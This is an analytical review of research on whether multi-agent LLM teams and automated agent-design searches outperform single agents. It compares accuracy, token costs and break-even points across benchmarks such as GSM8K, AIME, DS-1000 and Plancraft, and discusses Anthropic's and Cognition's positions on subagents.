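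A search pays for itself only if people use the resulting design often enough. Suppose the old agent costs $c_0$ per question and is right with probability $p_0$, the new one costs $c_1$ and is right with probability $p_1$, and the search costs $C$. The new agent has the lower cost per correct answer after

$$n = \frac{C}{c_0\,p_1/p_0 - c_1}$$

questions, provided the denominator is positive. In an invented case, the search costs $15, both agents cost one cent per question, and accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. The search then pays for itself after 15,000 questions. If the new agent costs 1.2 cents per question, it never does.

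El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, made this comparison for ADAS-style searches on four benchmarks. The best searches broke even at about 15,000 questions on MMLU and DROP, but never did on GPQA and MGSM. The meta-agent also learned little from its earlier designs. When it was given all of them, as in ADAS, the final agents averaged 52.2% on test questions, compared with 55.9% when it was given only the original hand-written agents. The best hand-written agent averaged 49.0%.

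Cost per correct answer is a sensible measure only if wrong answers do no harm. For Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, MASS's search cost $5.09, and each question then cost 0.14 cents, compared with 0.10 cents for a vote of nine. By the formula above, MASS would never break even. But it raised accuracy from 69.3% to 81.0%, and many users would pay the difference, since *Multi-Agent Design* reports that additional votes gained very little.

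*MetaAgent* (2025) argues that automatic design can also make a system more efficient to run. Its designs used fewer tokens per task than the hand-designed MetaGPT, which helped offset the tokens used in the search. This evidence comes from only 11 tasks in machine learning and software development.

Removing agents or messages from an existing team can also save money. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who also retested GPTSwarm, compared random removal with four methods that learn what to remove, all at the same removal rate. The average difference in accuracy was small, so many messages in these teams probably contributed very little.

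### Replies from builders in 2026

*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) points out that developers of these search methods, including ADAS, AFlow, MaAS and MASS, hadn't compared their teams with one agent using the same model and total number of calls. Many searches also relied on a stronger model to write the designs. Developers' own results can be optimistic too. *PACE* cites a system by Zixuan Ke and colleagues, the group behind MAS-Zero and MAS-Orchestra, that beat its developers' baselines by 8.9 points on average but fell 2.4 points short in a later audit.

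*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) introduces OneFlow, which searches for workflows much as AFlow does but then has one model play all the roles in a single conversation. The single agent matched teams built from copies of the same model, at lower cost, on benchmarks that included GSM8K, HumanEval and travel planning.

The saving comes from not reprocessing earlier text. If a conversation grows by 500 tokens at each of four steps, four separate agents process 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, or 5,000 in total. A single agent can store its earlier calculations and process each token only once, for a total of 2,000. The paper proves that the two arrangements give the same results under certain conditions, including that every role sees the whole conversation, so the proof doesn't cover voters who mustn't see each other's answers. OneFlow's search used Claude Sonnet 4 to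 design workflows for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, so some of its benefit may come from the stronger model's prompts.

*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) makes a stronger case for teams. For each task, the system chooses a team and specifies what each agent must deliver and how a supervisor will check it. Agents can build on a result only after it passes this check. On LongCLI-Bench, a set of 20 long programming tasks, AutoSwarm raised the success rates of three models by 10 to 15 percentage points over the same agent working alone. That is only two or three tasks, but every model improved in both runs.

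They also tested several kinds of team on 117 crafting problems from Plancraft, a simplified version of Minecraft, using GPT-5.6 Luna:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One agent | 60.7% |
| Codex with its built-in sub-agents | 59.0% |
| Agents that discuss and vote | 39.3% |
| Coordinator with three agents | 48.7% |
| Agents that exchange no messages | 70.1% |
| AutoSwarm | 74.4% |
| AutoSwarm without the supervisor's checks | 61.5% |

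AutoSwarm beat the single agent by 13.7 points, but agents that never communicated beat it by 9.4. The remaining 4.3 points are five problems in a single run. The supervisor's checks seem to have helped most, since removing them lowered the score by 12.8 points. Li, Li and Huang don't report how many tokens or dollars each system used, so a few more independent agents might have matched AutoSwarm for the same money.

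## Do the gains shrink as models improve?

Most of the experiments used models from 2022 to 2025, and stronger models may benefit less from these methods. Chain-of-thought prompting clearly helps recent models less, because they usually reason before answering even without being prompted to. The evidence on multi-agent teams is more mixed. Their advantage over a single agent has almost disappeared on some benchmarks, but on competition maths it first grew as models improved, then shrank.

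### Asking for reasoning that models already do

Sprague and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed more than 100 papers and found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with maths and logic. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning helped most in models that didn't reason by default. Reasoning models gained little or nothing from it but took longer to answer. The instruction might even hinder models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives the example of Mathstral, a maths model that wrote a complete step-by-step solution when its prompt contained only the problem.

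The gain from a step-by-step prompt depends partly on what the model does when asked for a direct answer, so a small gain doesn't mean that written reasoning has stopped being useful. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) showed this with 36 models in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They compared a step-by-step prompt with two kinds of direct answer. In one, the prompt asked for only the final answer. In the other, the program wrote the opening of the answer and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which left no room for working.

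Many models reasoned even when the prompt asked for only the answer. On average, 29 open models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions, and about two-thirds of those longer answers contained a reasoning step. Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model with its reasoning mode switched off, wrote long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions in its main test. Step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with asking for only the answer, but by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to answer immediately.

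A simple calculation accounts for most of the difference. Let $C$ be accuracy with the step-by-step prompt, $F$ accuracy with forced answers, and $w$ the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones and short answers are as accurate as forced ones, the gain over requested answers should be

$$(1-w)(C-F).$$

For Qwen4-Max this is 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

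The choice of baseline also affects whether stronger models seem to benefit less. On GSM8K, the open models with higher baseline accuracy gained less from step-by-step prompting when Ariel and colleagues used requested answers as the baseline, but more when they used forced answers. A study with the usual baseline could therefore wrongly conclude that stronger models benefit less from reasoning, when they don't need to be asked to reason. Forced answers are also an imperfect baseline, because starting a model's reply for it can change the answer in other ways.

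Users can no longer switch off reasoning in the current flagship models of three leading developers, so they must pay for at least some thinking tokens.

### Team gains on older and newer models

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the gains that developers had reported for their multi-agent systems with results from Gemini 2.0 Flash. They say the older results came from ChatGPT.

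| Benchmark | ChatGPT: one agent → team | Gain (points) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: one agent → team | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0% → 87.7% | 20.7 | 90.2% → 93.2% | 3.0 |
| MBPP | 52.2% → 68.2% | 16.0 | 79.6% → 80.8% | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 77% → 85% | 8 | 93.8% → 94.6% | 0.8 |

These gains come from subtracting the accuracies. The paper prints 10.7 instead of 20.7 for HumanEval and 9 instead of 8 for GSM8K.

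Better models may explain only part of this large fall, because the two sets of results differ in other ways. The developers reported the older figures, while Gao and colleagues ran the newer tests. The HumanEval row also seems to mix two systems. It is labelled MetaGPT, but its newer scores match the paper's detailed counts for Self-Collaboration, in which an analyst plans the program and a coder writes it. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT itself solved 79.3% of the problems, while a single agent solved 92.7%.

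Those detailed counts allow a better comparison because the same researchers ran every model. The table shows one agent's accuracy, then the team's. DS-1000 is a set of 1,000 data-science programming problems, and AIME covers the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | GSM8K, debate | AIME, debate | DS-1000, Self-Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.0% → 78.4% | 0% → 1.7% | 33.2% → 44.9% |
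| Llama 8B | 84.6% → 84.6% | 1.7% → 3.3% | 14.1% → 25.3% |
| Llama 70B | 91.4% → 91.6% | 6.7% → 16.7% | 25.0% → 47.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% → 90.0% | 13.3% → 18.3% | 50.4% → 47.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 93.2% → 92.8% | 16.7% → 21.7% | 26.1% → 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.8% → 94.6% | 25.0% → 38.3% | 62.9% → 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 88.3% → 91.7% | not tested |

On GSM8K, debate improved GPT-3.5's score by only 0.4 points on 500 problems, so the gain had little room to shrink with better models. The eight-point gain that Du and colleagues found on 100 problems may have been partly luck. On AIME, debate did little for the weakest models, raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 13.3 points, and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 3.3.

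The gain shrinks most clearly on DS-1000. The four models that scored lowest alone gained 9.5 to 22.7 points as teams, while the two strongest did slightly worse as teams than alone. But some of the early gain may have come from a weak baseline. A single agent averaged only 17 tokens per answer, compared with 156 for the team, so it probably did almost no written reasoning.

### The price of one more correct answer

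A small gain may still be worthwhile if it's cheap. If one agent uses $t_{\text{one}}$ tokens per problem and is right with probability $p_{\text{one}}$, and a team uses $t_{\text{team}}$ and is right with probability $p_{\text{team}}$, each additional correct answer costs

$$\frac{t_{\text{team}} - t_{\text{one}}}{p_{\text{team}} - p_{\text{one}}}$$

tokens. Gao and colleagues found that teams read between 1.2 and 220 times as many tokens as one agent and wrote between 2 and 22 times as many. The table applies the formula to their results with Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding input and output tokens together.

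| Benchmark | One agent → team | Extra tokens per problem | Tokens per additional correct answer | One agent's average tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.2% → 93.3% | 1,150 | 38,000 | 380 |
| MBPP | 79.6% → 80.8% | 1,160 | 97,000 | 350 |
| AIME | 25.0% → 38.3% | 57,900 | 434,000 | 8,400 |
| GSM8K | 94.0% → 93.6% | 5,800 | no gain | 330 |

On HumanEval, each additional correct answer from the team takes about a hundred times as many tokens as an average correct answer from a single agent. The figure for GSM8K depends on which accuracies belong with the token counts. With the 0.8-point gain in the earlier table, each additional correct answer would take about 720,000 tokens. But the paper also lists the same token use beside the accuracies shown here, 94.0% and 93.6%. If those are the right accuracies, the extra tokens produced no gain.

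These estimates are rough because some of the gains amount to only a few problems. On HumanEval, the team solved seven problems that the single agent missed but missed two that the single agent solved, a difference that could be chance. The AIME gain is more convincing because the team solved eight problems that the single agent missed and missed none that the single agent solved. But one debate on AIME used as many tokens as about 29 single answers, so a vote among many single answers might have achieved much of the gain.

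### Where one agent and a team differ

In Gao and colleagues' tests, the team and the single agent were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the questions. The researchers conclude that the hardest part of a task usually decides the result, because one agent is enough when the model can do that part, and more copies of the model usually don't help when it can't. A test with mixed teams supports this. A debate among Llama 8B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 15.0% on AIME. Upgrading all three models raised the score to 26.7%, barely above the 25.0% that the new Gemini model scored alone.

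Teams also lost answers that one agent got right. In one coding task, the other agents raised so many unlikely special cases that the coder produced a program that failed. In a maths debate, one solver found the correct answer, 55, but changed it to 28 after the summary for the next round mentioned only that the solvers disagreed. When the researchers shortened the analyst's messages to the coder, only about the first quarter of each message improved accuracy.

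Gao and colleagues suggest using a team only for difficult questions. In their routing method, a model first rates each question's difficulty, and only questions above a threshold go to the team. If a fraction $p$ of questions go to the team, the average cost is

$$C_{\text{rater}} + p\,C_{\text{team}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{one}}.$$

On a mixture of GSM8K and AIME, this was about 2% more accurate than always using the team, at half the cost. But this mixture was unusually easy to sort. When choosing directly between one agent and a team, the rater sent all 60 AIME problems to the team and 96% of the GSM8K problems to one agent. Questions of more similar difficulty would be a harder test.

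They also tested a cascade, which tries one agent first and calls the team only if the answer is wrong. It raised accuracy on DS-1000 from 62.9% for one agent to 71.2%. However, the cascade used the benchmark's answer key to decide which answers were wrong, so 71.2% is the share of problems that either the single agent or the team solved.

In another comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone completed 24 of 30 small software projects, while the multi-agent systems ChatDev and MetaGPT completed 10 and 11. Much of the difference may come from Gemini being a better model, because the multi-agent systems' programs came from an existing collection that included runs with the older GPT-4o.

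### Switching a model's own reasoning on

Switching built-in reasoning on and off in the same model is the best way to test whether it replaces multi-agent collaboration. Li, Yu and colleagues did this with Pangu-7B, a small open model. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 86.7% on the 30 AIME 2024 problems and from 84.1% to 95.7% on HumanEval, but only from 93.6% to 94.5% on GSM8K.

They then tested four workflows. In "plan-and-execute", one agent writes a plan and another follows it. In "reflection", a reviser criticises and rewrites a first answer. The other two were an ordinary debate and an "adversarial" one, in which two agents defend opposing answers before a judge. They reported results with reasoning on for only three combinations of workflow and benchmark. GSM-Hard is a harder version of GSM8K.

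| Benchmark and workflow | Reasoning off: one model → team | Reasoning on: one model → team |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, reflection | 84.1% → 89.0% | 95.7% → 91.5% |
| GSM-Hard, plan-and-execute | 61.7% → 63.4% | 65.9% → 64.5% |
| ARC-Challenge, debate | 86.9% → 90.3% | 90.0% → 91.6% |

All three teams did better than the single model when the model's own reasoning was turned off. With reasoning on, two did worse than the single model and the third had a smaller advantage. On HumanEval, the reviser solved eight more problems than the single model with reasoning off but seven fewer with it on, so it probably broke some programs that were already correct.

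But on two benchmarks, multi-agent reflection with built-in reasoning off beat a single model with it on, scoring 67.8% on GSM-Hard and 91.8% on ARC-Challenge. Reflection was also one of the two workflows that used the fewest tokens. Debate used many more tokens on ARC-Challenge for about the same accuracy, and some debates ran to about 70,000 tokens.

Longer runs tended to fail more often. On ARC-Challenge, most runs used either 2,000 to 4,000 tokens or 6,000 to 10,000, and the failures were concentrated in the higher group. Failures also used more tokens with reasoning on. The extra tokens may not have caused the failures, since harder questions probably led to both longer discussions and more mistakes. But a system could still use a rising token count as a signal to stop or ask for help.

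### Teams may need a minimum of ability

In some experiments, very weak models gained less from working in teams than stronger models did. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested teams on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks such as configuring a server from a command line. They started with one agent and added testers, planners and other roles two at a time. In the table, "Every time" is the share of tasks solved in every run, out of those solved at least once.

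| Agents | GPT-5-mini: accuracy | GPT-5-mini: every time | GPT-5-nano: accuracy | GPT-5-nano: every time | Output tokens, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 42% | 9.7% | 11% | 1 |
| 3 | 34.1% | 46% | 9.0% | 11% | 2.0–2.1 |
| 5 | 34.8% | 36% | 10.5% | 5% | 2.4–2.6 |
| 7 | 31.5% | 46% | 10.5% | 5% | 4.2–4.4 |

GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose 5.2 points with five agents. The weaker GPT-5-nano gained almost nothing, although its agents sent work back for revision more often. GPT-5-mini was less accurate with seven agents than with five, largely because an average of 50 tasks per run timed out, compared with about three for a single agent. The best team's gain was smaller, at 2.9 points, when measured by the share of individual tests passed.

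The low consistency also affects the comparison. One GPT-5-mini agent solved 38 of the 89 tasks (43%) at least once in three runs, well above the five-agent team's average of 34.8%, with only slightly more output. Someone who could check the results would therefore do better to run a single agent three times than the team once. The team solved more tasks at least once, 47, but taking advantage of that would also require checking the results.

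Sander and colleagues also ran the five-agent team with the much stronger GPT-5.3-Codex, and the team scored 71.5%. They didn't test a single agent in the same scaffold, so the team's contribution is unknown. The score was in the middle of the leaderboard's results for that model, which suggests the team had no large advantage.

A model's ability seems to matter especially when it corrects other agents' work. When Li, Yu and colleagues gave three small models the same draft programs to revise, their success rates on HumanEval ranged from 79.3% to 92.1%. When the models wrote plans or combined answers instead, their scores differed by less than two points. There is a similar pattern when single models use tools. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), which tests how well models propose scientific ideas, access to tools helped the strongest quarter of 28 models most and made the weakest quarter slightly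 worse.

### Is the decline partly a statistical effect?

Kim and colleagues proposed that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of a task set. But comparing gains with single-agent scores can make gains seem to shrink even when they don't. If a single agent scores above its true ability by chance, the team's score doesn't get the same boost, so the gain looks smaller. If the agent scores below its true ability, the gain looks larger.

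Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, calculate the size of this effect. Suppose the team's true gain changes by $\beta$ points for each additional point of ability, and a proportion $\lambda$ of the variation in measured single-agent scores reflects real differences. With independent random errors, the measured slope is then

$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda).$$

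If ability does not affect the gain ($\beta = 0$) and 10% of the variation in scores is luck, the measured slope is −0.1. An agent that scores 20 points higher would then seem to gain two points less from a team. This bias is larger when each score comes from only a few tasks.

To avoid this problem, Yang and Shi estimated each model's ability from different kinds of tasks. They compared one agent with a team of three on simulated customer service, using six models and limiting the team's tokens. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task that passed their main technical checks, and tied in the other. Its loss appeared to grow by 0.41 points for each point of ability, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.51 to a gain of 0.68, which is compatible with a steep decline or with none.

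The experiment is weak evidence against teams in general. The agent that planned the work couldn't see the descriptions of the available tools, and the other agent exactly followed only about a quarter of its instructions to change data. Running out of tokens accounted for about three-quarters of the average loss. When the researchers removed the token limit for three combinations where a single agent scored around 45% or lower, one team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens.

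*PACE* finds that any threshold depends on the kind of task and the resources allowed. In Choi and colleagues' tests, for example, debate's average gain over a single answer was 11.2 points when single answers were less than 45% accurate, and still 3.4 points when they were more accurate.

### Newer models

*Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that scaffolds can become outdated quickly. The researchers tested agents on past machine-learning competitions and counted how often their results would have won a medal. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, the developer's own scaffold won medals 16.7% of the time on 16 tasks, and two of three custom scaffolds did better, at 18.8% and 25.0%. With the stronger V4.1-Flash, the developer's scaffold reached 77.1%, while the custom ones reached 37.5% to 68.8% despite having two to four times as much time. This may be because developers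 now train models to work with their own scaffolds.

Yet the same study found that two different agents could do better than one. The agents took turns working on a shared set of files, and each started its turn with an empty context. Across five configurations, the pairs' medal rate on 75 competitions was on average 3.3 percentage points higher than that of their stronger member alone, a difference of two to three competitions. Clearing the context may explain part of this gain, as it did in Anchan and Sen's ledger task.

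Extra attempts still help strong models if software can check them. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the formal descriptions that a solver uses for problems such as scheduling. A single attempt improved results on 64 test cases, and choosing the best of five independent attempts improved results on 101. An agent that could test and repair its work improved results on 102.8 on average, no clear advantage over the best of five.

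Apparently no published test compares a team with one agent at equal computation on the flagship models of late 2026. The comparisons above use smaller or earlier models, or single agents, so they can't show whether the remaining gains from teams persist on those flagship models.

### Three possible explanations

Part of the decline comes from saturated benchmarks, which leave little room for a gain. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of the single agent's errors that the team removes:

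$$\frac{p_{\text{team}} - p_{\text{one}}}{1 - p_{\text{one}}}.$$

On AIME, debate's gain fell from 13.3 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 3.3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But debate cut errors from 45 to 37 (18%) with Flash and from seven to five (29%) with Pro. With so few errors left, this is too little evidence that debate became more effective, but it gives no sign that it became less so. On DS-1000, the multi-agent team gave no benefit even though Gemini 2.0 Flash still failed 37% of the problems, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain that result.

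Training has also given models some of what scaffolds used to provide. Qwen4-Max reasoned even when asked not to, and using a team of Pangu-7B agents no longer helped on HumanEval when the model's own reasoning was on. The Pangu result is particularly useful because the model and benchmark stayed the same, which rules out a better base model or an easier test as the cause. Its main weakness is that it covers only one small model and three workflows.

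Gao and colleagues also suggest that newer models use long contexts better, which would remove one reason to divide work among agents. This can't explain much of the decline in their own tests, because most of the tasks were short. The average GSM8K prompt for one agent was 97 tokens. Better use of long contexts could matter more on longer tasks, but even recent agents seem to slow down on those. In the machine-learning competitions, a single agent's responses were on average 30% to 45% shorter in hours three to five than in the first two hours, as further improvements became rarer. Agents that took turns with fresh contexts slowed down much less.

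## Which tasks reward dividing the work?

Teams of agents have gained most on tasks with parts that members can work on separately, and lost most on tasks where each step depends on the one before. The main evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who ran one agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks that require tools. Their scores support this broad pattern fairly well, but the numerical rules they derive from it are much less certain.

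### One agent and four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from small ones such as GPT-5-nano up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All nine ran on four of the benchmarks and eight ran on the other two, which makes 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Each team had three working agents:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
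- In a decentralized team, the agents debate for three rounds.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator divides up the task and checks the agents' results, for up to five rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents message each other.

Finance Agent tests research that an entry-level analyst would do, and WorkBench covers office tasks such as email and scheduling. The scores are averages across the models, and the whole-number scores are estimates based on relative changes in the paper.

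| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 50 | 34.9% | 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100 | 31.8% | 21% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| WorkBench | 100 | 62.9% | 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 20 | 34.4% | 35.0% | 32.2% | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 52.2% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Plancraft | 100 | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

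Kim and colleagues report headline changes of +80.8% on Finance Agent and −70.0% on Plancraft, which are a gain of 28.2 percentage points and a loss of 39.8. Every kind of team gained on Finance Agent and lost on Plancraft, including the hybrid team, which scored 60.4% and 34.6%. No team in the table gained more than 3.5 points on any of the other four benchmarks.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are imprecise because each model attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 20 points either way. The averages for these two benchmarks also include a ninth model, Gemini 3 Flash, although the paper counts eight.

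### Why financial analysis gained and crafting lost

Records of individual runs suggest an explanation. In one Plancraft task, a single agent had to make a diorite wall. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall, all in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one quick call and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do, while the others mainly added messages.

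On a finance question, a single agent searched for merger news, then looked at company filings, and spent its remaining turns following one lead after another, so its research was too narrow. The team assigned regulatory news to one agent, filings to another and the effects on operations to a third. These agents could work without waiting for one another, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

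The independent team did worst of all on Plancraft even though its agents exchanged no messages, so communication can't be the cause. If each agent had worked with a single agent's full budget, picking one agent's result at random would have scored about 57%, not 17%. The loss must come from giving each agent fewer steps or from joining the outputs without choosing among them. In Li, Li and Huang's tests on Plancraft, agents that exchanged no messages did better than a single agent, and a coordinator with three agents did worse. Dividing a crafting task seems to lower scores, though having several agents each attempt the whole task doesn't necessarily do so.

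Kim and colleagues also give each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, and expect teams to lose above about 0.40. The score adds little. Finance Agent (0.407) and Plancraft (0.419) have almost the same score but opposite results. The score also partly reflects how much teams lost on each benchmark, so it can't independently predict that loss.

### How much extra work the teams did

Kim and colleagues measure overhead as the extra reasoning turns a team takes relative to a single agent. They also report each arrangement's successes per thousand tokens. Dividing each success rate by that figure gives a rough estimate of relative token use.

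| | One agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | none | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Estimated tokens, relative to one agent | 1 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all the systems had the same token budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. The single agent and the centralized team had almost equal success rates, 46.6% and 46.3%, so equal token use would have given them almost equal successes per token. Instead, the single agent had about three times as many successes per token.

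The limits on iterations weren't equal either, judging by the paper's list of settings. A single agent could take at most 10, while a centralized team could take up to 45 (three per agent in each of five rounds), not counting the orchestrator. Even equal numbers of iterations wouldn't guarantee equal token use, since one iteration might be a short tool call and another a long analysis.

Some of the 28-point gain on Finance Agent may therefore come from more searches. A single agent with 30 or 40 iterations would have been a better comparison. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the hand-designed team in Jwalapuram and colleagues' finance task far outscored a vote that cost about the same. The Plancraft result is more reliable, since the teams there did much worse than a single agent even though they could take more steps.

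### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 results to predict how well an arrangement will do. Leaving out smaller terms, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. More agents help when this is positive and hurt when it is negative. It reaches zero at $P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17$, which the paper converts to a score of about 45%.

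The averages in the first table fit this rule only loosely. A single agent scored 62.9% on WorkBench, well above the threshold, yet a decentralized team gained 3.5 points. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored 34.4%, well below the threshold, and no team gained more than 0.6 points. OpenAI's models scored 46.5% alone on Finance Agent and 79% in centralized teams. The exact gain is doubtful, however, because the paper's figures for the three developers' centralized teams average more than its overall figure for centralized teams.

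The threshold's position is also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.7 above it.

Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding because the coefficient on the single-agent score stays significant (p = 0.004) when they allow for similarities among results from the same benchmark. But that coefficient is positive, which means only that every arrangement tends to do better on tasks where a single agent does better. The threshold depends on how the single-agent score interacts with team size, and the p-value for that interaction rises from 0.004 to 0.105 under the same check. A related interaction remains significant (p = 0.030). It suggests that arrangements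 in which errors spread more easily lose more where a single agent is already strong, which gives the general idea some support.

The measures of coordination add very little to the predictions. Cross-validated $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that a regression predicts in data left out of the fitting. The full equation, which has 20 parameters, had an $R^2$ of 0.373, compared with 0.360 for one that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents. This difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of the full equation's $R^2$ between parts of the data, which was 0.170. The full equation also has the worst AIC of the four versions tested, at −236.3, compared with −238.8 for the simplest. AIC penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better, but the paper describes the full equation's AIC as the best.

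One reason may be that Kim and colleagues used the same values for an arrangement's overhead, message density and error measures on every benchmark. With five arrangements, the regression had only five sets of values from which to separate their effects.

The rule appears to do better on two further tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of 16 cases. In their detailed scores, comparing each single agent with the best of its four teams gives 15 correct predictions out of 16, while comparing it with the teams' average gives 13. Scores from 20 tasks are also especially prone to the statistical effect that Yang and Shi describe, in which a single agent that scores low by chance makes its team look helpful.

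The other test used three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% alone to 48% in its best team, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. These gains match the rule's prediction, although choosing the best of four equally good teams could by itself raise a score by up to about five points. The full equation did less well, picking the hybrid team for all three new models although that team was never the best. It had picked the best arrangement in 87% of cases held out from the original data.

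### Anthropic's research system and Cognition's objection

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, sends out several subagents to search in parallel, and writes a report from their findings. On Anthropic's own set of research questions, this system beat a single agent by 90.2%. That is a relative gain, and Anthropic didn't publish the baseline. If the scores were percentages, the single agent scored at most about 53%, since a higher baseline would put the multi-agent system above 100%.

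According to Constellation Research, Anthropic found that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat. The multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

Sceptics could cite that last figure as evidence that the gain comes from computation. Anthropic argues that one agent can't easily use so many tokens because its context window fills up, while each subagent starts with an empty one. Both explanations could be right. A correlation with token use doesn't show what a single agent would have achieved with four times as many tokens, especially if it periodically cleared its context.

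Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against building multi-agent teams. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes its two principles: agents should share their full working records as well as individual messages, and "actions carry implicit decisions", which lead to bad results when they conflict. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl, 2025), which summarises a discussion with Cognition's Walden Yan, gives the example of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent might draw a background in the style of a different game while another makes a bird that doesn't match it.

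Giving every agent the full record would prevent some of these conflicts, but it would also fill every context window with the same text, which would remove much of the reason for having subagents.

LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* points out that the two companies were considering different tasks, and that teams of agents that mainly read are easier to build than teams that write. When two subagents find conflicting facts, the lead agent can compare them or report both, but conflicting changes to a program may stop it from working.

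Both companies later moved towards a middle position. In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it used a few multi-agent workflows in Devin. It describes them as a narrow class in which several agents "contribute intelligence" but only one makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists examples, including a separate agent that reviews code and a small, fast model that consults a larger one when needed.

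Anthropic has become more cautious about multi-agent systems. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports that the company's January 2026 guidance warned that most developers don't need them and that they typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. In April, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommended starting with the simplest pattern that could work. By October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) explained how to merge subagents back into a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. Anthropic says this can improve quality and reduce both cost and delay.

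The October advice came from work with customers whose systems resembled company organisation charts, with one subagent for invoices, another for shipping and another for returns. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the article, lists lost detail at each handover and overlapping subagents among the problems. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, so outsiders can't check the comparisons. But Anthropic sells tokens, so advice to use fewer of them runs against its short-term interest.

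### Saving time while using more tokens

Even when a team is no more accurate than one agent, it may finish sooner. If the parts of a task take times $t_1, \dots, t_w$ and planning and combining take $c$, then

$$\text{time for one agent} = \sum_i t_i, \qquad \text{time for a team} = c + \max_i t_i.$$

Agents working in parallel finish when the slowest one does, but the user pays for the tokens that all of them use. The AI Engineer, in *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, gives the example of finding every board member of the 65 information-technology companies in the S&P 500. If each company takes two minutes, one agent needs 130 minutes. Five agents with 13 companies each need 26 minutes, and if planning and combining the results take another four, the team finishes in 30. If one agent takes twice as long to search its 13 companies, the team needs 56 minutes.

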